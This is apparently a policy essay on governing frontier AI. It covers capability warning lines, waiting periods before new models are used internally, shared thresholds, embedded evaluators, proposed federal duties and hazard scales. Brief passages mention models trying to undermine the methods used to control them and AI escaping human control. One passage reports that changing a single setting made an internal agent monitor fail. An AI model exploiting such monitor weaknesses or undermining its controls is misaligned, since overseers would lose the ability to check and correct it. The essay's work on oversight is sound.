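Suppose capability doubles every three months, tests come every six months, and safeguards take three months to install. In the worst case, a model scores just below the warning line in a test on 1 January, so nobody acts. By the next test, on 1 July, capability has doubled twice, to four times the line. The developer starts work on the safeguards, which are ready on 1 October, when capability has reached eight times the line. The line therefore has to be at one-eighth of the threshold.

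If capability doubles every d months, tests come every t months and installation takes s months, the line should be set at 2^(−(t + s)/d) times the threshold.

| Capability doubles every | Tests every | Safeguards take | Warning line, as a share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 6 months | 3 months | 1/8 |
| 3 months | 3 months | 3 months | 1/4 |
| 3 months | 6 months | No time, because they are ready in advance | 1/4 |
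| 3 months | 1 month | 3 months | About 2/5 |
| 2 months | 6 months | 3 months | About 1/23 |

If tests can understate a model's capability by half, each of these figures has to be halved again.

Anthropic's first policy similarly included a sixfold buffer, and Google DeepMind uses early warning tests. At the growth rate in the example, a sixfold buffer lasts almost eight months. That leaves nearly five months to install safeguards if models are tested every three months, but less than two if they are tested every six. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, considers outside assessments particularly valuable for models that are approaching or have reached a capability threshold.

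A line this low will raise false alarms, because a model at one-eighth of the threshold is nine months away from it and the developer may never build the more capable version. False alarms are tolerable if the duties at the line are light. Light duties also give developers little reason to stop below the line. In the worked example on economic theory, a duty that costs 2 instead of 50 makes developers hold back by at most 2 units of capability instead of 10.

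The calculation is hard to apply because it needs a scale on which doubling has a clear meaning. Effective compute provides one, but one-eighth of the ability to design a pathogen is difficult to define. The calculation also assumes steady growth. If a new training method raises capability tenfold between two tests, a model can pass both the line and the threshold before the second test. Testing unfinished models during training would catch some of these jumps.

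### A wait before a new model builds the next one

A developer can also hold a new model back until the safeguards are ready. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a legally required wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a developer can use a significantly more capable model to improve future models. He is concerned about recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help to build better models, which then do the same. Under his proposal, an agency could lengthen the wait. In the meantime, Anthropic will try a 14-day wait of its own.

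*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a stricter design. Staff could use a new model version only for safety testing until a set number of days after the company had filed the version's hash with an auditor. A hash is a short code computed from the model's exact weights, so the company could not test one version and use another. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named version early, for example to counter a model that was already causing damage. Training could continue during the wait, partly because banning it would give developers a reason to submit fewer versions for testing.

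Both waits delay research by less than their full length, because staff can keep using the previous model. Suppose a new model lets researchers work 20% faster. During a 14-day wait, they do 14 days' worth of work with the old model instead of 16.8. Once they have the new model, they can make up the difference in 2.3 days, so the wait delays their research by only that long. If the new model doubled their speed, the same wait would delay them by seven days. A wait therefore slows research most when the new model is a large advance, which is also when testers most need the time.

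In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) simulated the effect of waiting periods over many generations of models. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. They used a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, where Eli Lifland works. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. These are medians with wide ranges around them. The two sets of estimates roughly agree, but that is weak confirmation because they come from the same forecasting model.

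Anthropic is also delaying a pretraining run by six weeks. Lifland's modelling suggests this will delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks that is a slight underestimate.

These delays are short by Amodei's own standard. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock conclude that his proposals in their current form would not add that much time.

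Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, reaches a similar conclusion with simpler arithmetic. If six more generations of models remain before AI escapes human control, and research stops completely during each wait, 14-day waits add only 84 days in total. He objects that Anthropic will not adopt the longer wait unless its rivals do, and thinks a company that might destroy the world should stop whatever its rivals do. Lifland wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while the United States seeks an international agreement, above all with China. He expects making superintelligence safe to take many years, longer than the American lead.

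Amodei rejects a halt as neither feasible nor desirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the technology has great benefits, and that developers can build it safely. He describes the 14-day wait as only a small first step. Much of this disagreement depends on how long the safety research will take. Longer waits combined with other limits might provide enough time if the research takes a year or two, but a 90-day wait makes little difference if it takes many years.

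A wait can still provide time for testing. Ninety days would cover the three months of installation in the earlier example, so the warning line for this one use could rise to a quarter of the threshold. Fourteen days is long enough for quick tests but not for a laboratory trial. A wait does not prevent theft, however, because a thief can copy the weights as soon as they exist. It would not have prevented the break-ins of summer 2026 either, because those happened during testing, which both designs allow.

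### Proof of safeguards before each shared threshold

A developer that waits alone may lose ground to rivals that don't, which was one of Anthropic's reasons for rewriting its policy in February. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, also published on 30 November, calls instead for shared safety standards. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before going beyond each of a series of capability thresholds. OpenAI also wants "evolving limits" on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

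According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI wants the first check to focus on how well people can monitor a model. It has not said where the threshold should be or how a developer would pass the check.

OpenAI suggests using perplexity, alongside other tests, to judge when a model reaches a threshold. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that always gives the correct next token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and raising that probability to one in two lowers the perplexity to 2.

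Unlike training compute, perplexity improves when training methods do, so a developer could not stay below the threshold by training more efficiently. But companies would have to measure it on the same text, and that text could not appear in any of their models' training data. A perplexity threshold would also miss abilities that come from tools or longer reasoning, and it could miss a specialised biology model that predicts ordinary text badly but might still be dangerous.

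Downes (2026), in a commentary on the proposal, calls it a fancy way of saying there are no limits. OpenAI answers that the limits should change as confidence in safety improves and human capabilities grow. Downes's criticism will be hard to rebut until someone sets a numerical threshold and has the power to refuse a developer that fails to meet it.

A September letter posted by the New York State Assembly (2026) makes a firmer proposal, that all frontier laboratories negotiate a common framework for the pace of development that third parties can verify. The signatories do not see this as a replacement for government action. Companies may need government help to reach an agreement, because rivals that slow down together can look like a cartel. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult.

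Lifland doubts that thresholds and safety arguments are currently the right way to control the pace. He sees more promise in capping the compute companies use for AI research. A cap would avoid disputes over whether a developer's safety argument is good enough, but it would treat careful and careless developers alike.

### Putting the burden of proof on the developer

A shared threshold is of little use if nobody can tell whether a model has crossed it. OpenAI's proposal puts the burden of proof on the developer. Apollo Research, which tests models for signs that they deceive their developers, favours a similar approach in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Developers would make specific safety claims, and outside evaluators would try to verify or falsify them.

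The burden of proof matters most in the zone of ambiguity, where a model passes the quick tests but nobody knows whether it helps in practice. The imaginary law described earlier applies its full duties to a model that doubles a novice's chance of completing a dangerous procedure. Suppose 15% of novices succeed unaided, and the law allows a 5% risk of wrongly clearing a model at the threshold. If the model gives no help, the developer needs about 150 volunteers in each group for an 80% chance of clearing it. If the model raises the success rate to 22.5%, still below the threshold, the developer needs about 680 in each group.

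Proof is therefore fairly easy to get for a harmless model and very hard to get for one near the threshold. By the time a developer had recruited and trained enough people to test a model near the threshold, it would probably have replaced the model. In practice, such models would stay in the upper tier whether they belonged there or not. That is reasonable if the upper tier means more testing and better security, but much harder to defend if it means a ban on release.

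### Evaluators inside the company

Outsiders can check a developer's claims more easily if they can see its systems. Embedded evaluators work inside the company, with access similar to an employee's. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) makes the case for them and describes the first trials.

In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks testing the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. The employee found that changing one software setting made the system mislabel agents' activity and fail to monitor it. METR thought this flaw would have been very hard to spot without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

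That summer METR and Redwood Research worked inside OpenAI to investigate the Hugging Face incident. They planned to spend two days there but spent six. They could not query the model involved, and the incident was so large that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting evaluators on an ongoing basis, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised employee-like access soon afterwards. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations. One of them, Apollo Research, says in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that it will send six people for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine the methods used to control them. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) praises the choice of partners but says the agreements fall short of Altman's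 promise.

Developers have reasons to be wary, since evaluators may learn trade secrets, find problems that lead to lawsuits, and take up staff time. Charnock and colleagues suggest company laptops, supervised rooms, activity logs, and a delay before an evaluator can join a competitor. In the United States, certain senior bank examiners must already wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised. Charnock and colleagues accept that developers will have to bear some of the legal and reputational risk, because evaluations are meant to find problems.

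One proposal is to keep evaluators at the developer continuously, since its systems may change soon after a short visit. American regulators already do this in other industries, with at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear plant and a permanent presence at banks with more than $500 billion in assets. Evaluators may grow too close to the people they assess. Rotating evaluators and having colleagues outside the company review their findings would help.

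Their employer's finances matter too. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), signed by more than 100 people, would bar developers from owning or governing the organisations that evaluate them, doing other significant business with those organisations, or making payment depend on the findings. A developer could still pick an evaluator with a reputation for leniency. Anthropic's June framework suggests that agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random in high-stakes cases. A similar reform made pollution auditors in Gujarat more accurate.

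Outside checking can also increase in smaller steps than most duties. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit to continuous verification that can withstand deception. A law could require higher levels as capability rises, instead of moving a developer from no outside scrutiny to a permanent team in one step.

Embedded evaluators can reveal whether a company tested its model half-heartedly, but they cannot clear up an ambiguous laboratory result. They may also be unable to act on what they find. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors knew of 31 unresolved problems when the bank failed. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to publish detailed reports at least every quarter and take serious or unresolved concerns to the developer's board or another oversight body. If that fails, particularly serious concerns should eventually go to a government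 body, which is the only one of these steps that could lead to an order the company cannot refuse.

### Duties for every large developer

Anthropic's June 2026 framework would give the American government such a power, along with duties for all developers above its compute and financial thresholds. Under Anthropic's proposal, each developer would have to:

- test its models for dangers in biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated research that makes the other three worse
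- publish and follow a safety framework, and certify each year that it has done so
- publish a risk report at least every six months, covering released models and any substantially riskier ones that it uses internally
- report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them
- engage at least one independent evaluator, starting within six months of the law's passage
- protect its models and training systems against outsiders and its own staff

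California and New York already require test summaries, safety frameworks and reports on new models, as Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* acknowledges. Requirements for regular risk reports and independent evaluators would be new.

Anthropic offers several options for stopping a dangerous model. An agency could act if a developer failed to publish the required reports, chose an unqualified or biased evaluator, or gave the evaluator too little time or access. It could also act if the developer or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. The agency could then fine the developer or bar it from releasing further models until it corrected the problem. In extreme cases, the agency could restrict models already in use.

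The framework also lists ways to prevent overreach. For example, the agency might have to go to court, with temporary orders available for imminent dangers, and might be barred from acting on its own assessment of risk. An agency with these limits could not easily issue an unexplained order like the one Anthropic received that month. But it also could not act if it noticed a danger that both the developer and the evaluator had missed.

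Lifland thinks governments should be able to block models, because he does not trust companies to weigh the public's interests against their own. He doubts that any procedure can avoid contested judgements while the science of risk assessment is so immature.

Critics also disagree about whom these rules would favour. Anthropic's financial thresholds would exempt small developers from the fixed costs of compliance, but Lawfare notes that start-ups dispute whether similar exemptions in state laws spare them those costs. It recommends judging a law by companies' experience rather than by its written exemptions. A waiting period might favour smaller companies more directly. Anthropic's version applies only to models that advance the frontier, so rivals could catch up while the leader waited.

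Another concern is that large developers will accept light federal duties in return for protection from stricter state laws. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that the plan to override state law in OpenAI's June framework is far more developed than its threshold definitions, measurement methods or the institutions that would assess models. If a federal law covered only large developers and stopped states from going further, no state could cover a small laboratory with a dangerous model.

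Anthropic's framework would let Congress override state laws only for the specific functions that a rigorous federal law covers. Amodei now says that a federal law should mostly set a minimum and leave states free to go further. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) strongly agrees with Amodei on this point, though he considers even Anthropic's safety standards woefully inadequate.

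### A government hazard scale

Basic duties for large developers still do not cover small biology laboratories. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American proposal from November, instead bases its requirements on how dangerous a model is. Federal science, defence, intelligence and health agencies would jointly set hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would test the levels against real incidents and publish them within six months. Independent examiners inside the companies would check the safeguards.

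This scale is based on the Energy Department's categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories. Anthropic also borrowed from biosafety levels, and its trouble defining its own levels is the best argument against the idea. A group of agencies would face the same difficulties under a six-month deadline. Nobody can measure an AI model's hazard as directly as an inspector can weigh the nuclear material at a site.

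A government scale would still have an important advantage over a company's own, because a developer could lobby to change its thresholds but could not replace them itself. Anthropic replaced its own threshold for automated research just as its models were approaching it. A government scale might also work better for cyberattacks than for biology, since a successful cyberattack proves that the ability exists. China is also considering how to grade risks, and *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), from the national standards committee TC260, includes an appendix of grading principles.

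*Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, identifies ten gaps in how Britain governs AI. They include the lack of a legal right of access to models, controls on training and internal use, safety evidence before release, and a power to stop dangerous systems. The committee also lists stronger safeguards for "irreversible release", which presumably means publishing a model's weights. Such a rule could apply to small models as well as large ones, because nobody can recall the weights of either. The committee cannot make law, so the proposals depend on the government and Parliament.

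A hazard scale or a legal right of access would cover the small laboratory only if the regulator knew that its model existed. The regulator would therefore also need a simple way to find such models, for example a short registration form for anyone who trains a model mainly on biological data. The form could ask about the compute, the data and the intended users, and the regulator could then choose which models to test.

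### Catching developers that stay below the line

A hazard scale would reduce one form of avoidance. A developer can stay below a compute threshold by stopping a training run at 9.7 × 10^25 FLOP, but this would not lower the model's place on a hazard scale because it would not change what the finished model can do. As long as laws set thresholds by compute, regulators need other ways to prevent this.

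Averages help counter the cutbacks banks make at year-end to stay under a threshold, but they are the wrong measure of a model's security. For compute, a running 12-month total like the one in the Michigan bill is more useful, because a developer cannot reduce it by splitting one large run into several within the year.

A regulator with the power to designate models, as the European Commission has, can reach a developer that honestly stops just below the threshold. The main worry is arbitrary treatment. To guard against it, Anthropic proposes that an agency hold models with equivalent capabilities to the same standards and that developers be able to challenge its decisions quickly in court. The power to designate is in some tension with other limits Anthropic proposes, because an agency that could act only on a fixed list of violations could not designate a model whose developer had broken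 no rule.

A developer can't prepare for unannounced checks the way some American counties appear to have prepared for days when air monitors were running. Suppose a developer leaves its security weak on 10% of days. It can easily avoid being caught by a single announced inspection. With four random checks a year, the chance that at least one falls on a day of weak security is 1 − 0.9^4, or 34%. With 12 checks it is 72%. But if security is weak on only three days a year, 12 checks have about a 9% chance of finding it, so a regulator would also need continuous logs to catch such short lapses.

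Charnock and colleagues point out that a surprise visit is expensive if the company has to vet the visitors, supervise them and perhaps interrupt a training run. They add that developers may not accept such visits voluntarily, and that surprise adds little where a developer could not manipulate the evidence anyway. Embedded evaluators would avoid much of the expense because they would already have clearance and access. Each morning they could choose which system to examine without telling the company in advance.

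### Loosening oversight after a good record

The proposals so far mostly set oversight by capability. A regulator could also relax some checks as a developer or a system builds up a good record, as the Chinese energy-efficiency officials did once they knew the firms. Suppose a regulator lets an AI prescribe acne treatments. A doctor has to approve every prescription for the first 100 patients before it is issued. For the next 400, the doctor reviews the AI's decisions after they are made, and from then on checks only a weekly sample.

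If a doctor finds no errors in 100 cases, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 500 cases without an error, the upper limit falls to 0.6%, which may be low enough for acne cream. To show that a serious harm happens less than once in 10,000 cases, the company would need about 30,000 cases in which that harm did not occur.

Sampling can also miss a sudden change. Suppose the doctor checks 25 prescriptions a week and an update makes the AI wrong in 2% of cases. The chance of catching at least one error is about 40% in the first week and 78% over three weeks. A regulator should therefore go back to checking every case after a major update.

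Anthropic's framework applies the same principle in the other direction, with fines that rise with repeated violations and with the developer's worldwide revenue. Neither approach suits the most severe dangers. A developer could go years without a catastrophe and still have a model capable of causing one, so a clean record is weak evidence about rare harms and should not reduce the minimum duties set by capability. Developers also replace their models often. If a company releases a more capable model every three months, much of the evidence about the last one is out of date before it can justify any relief.
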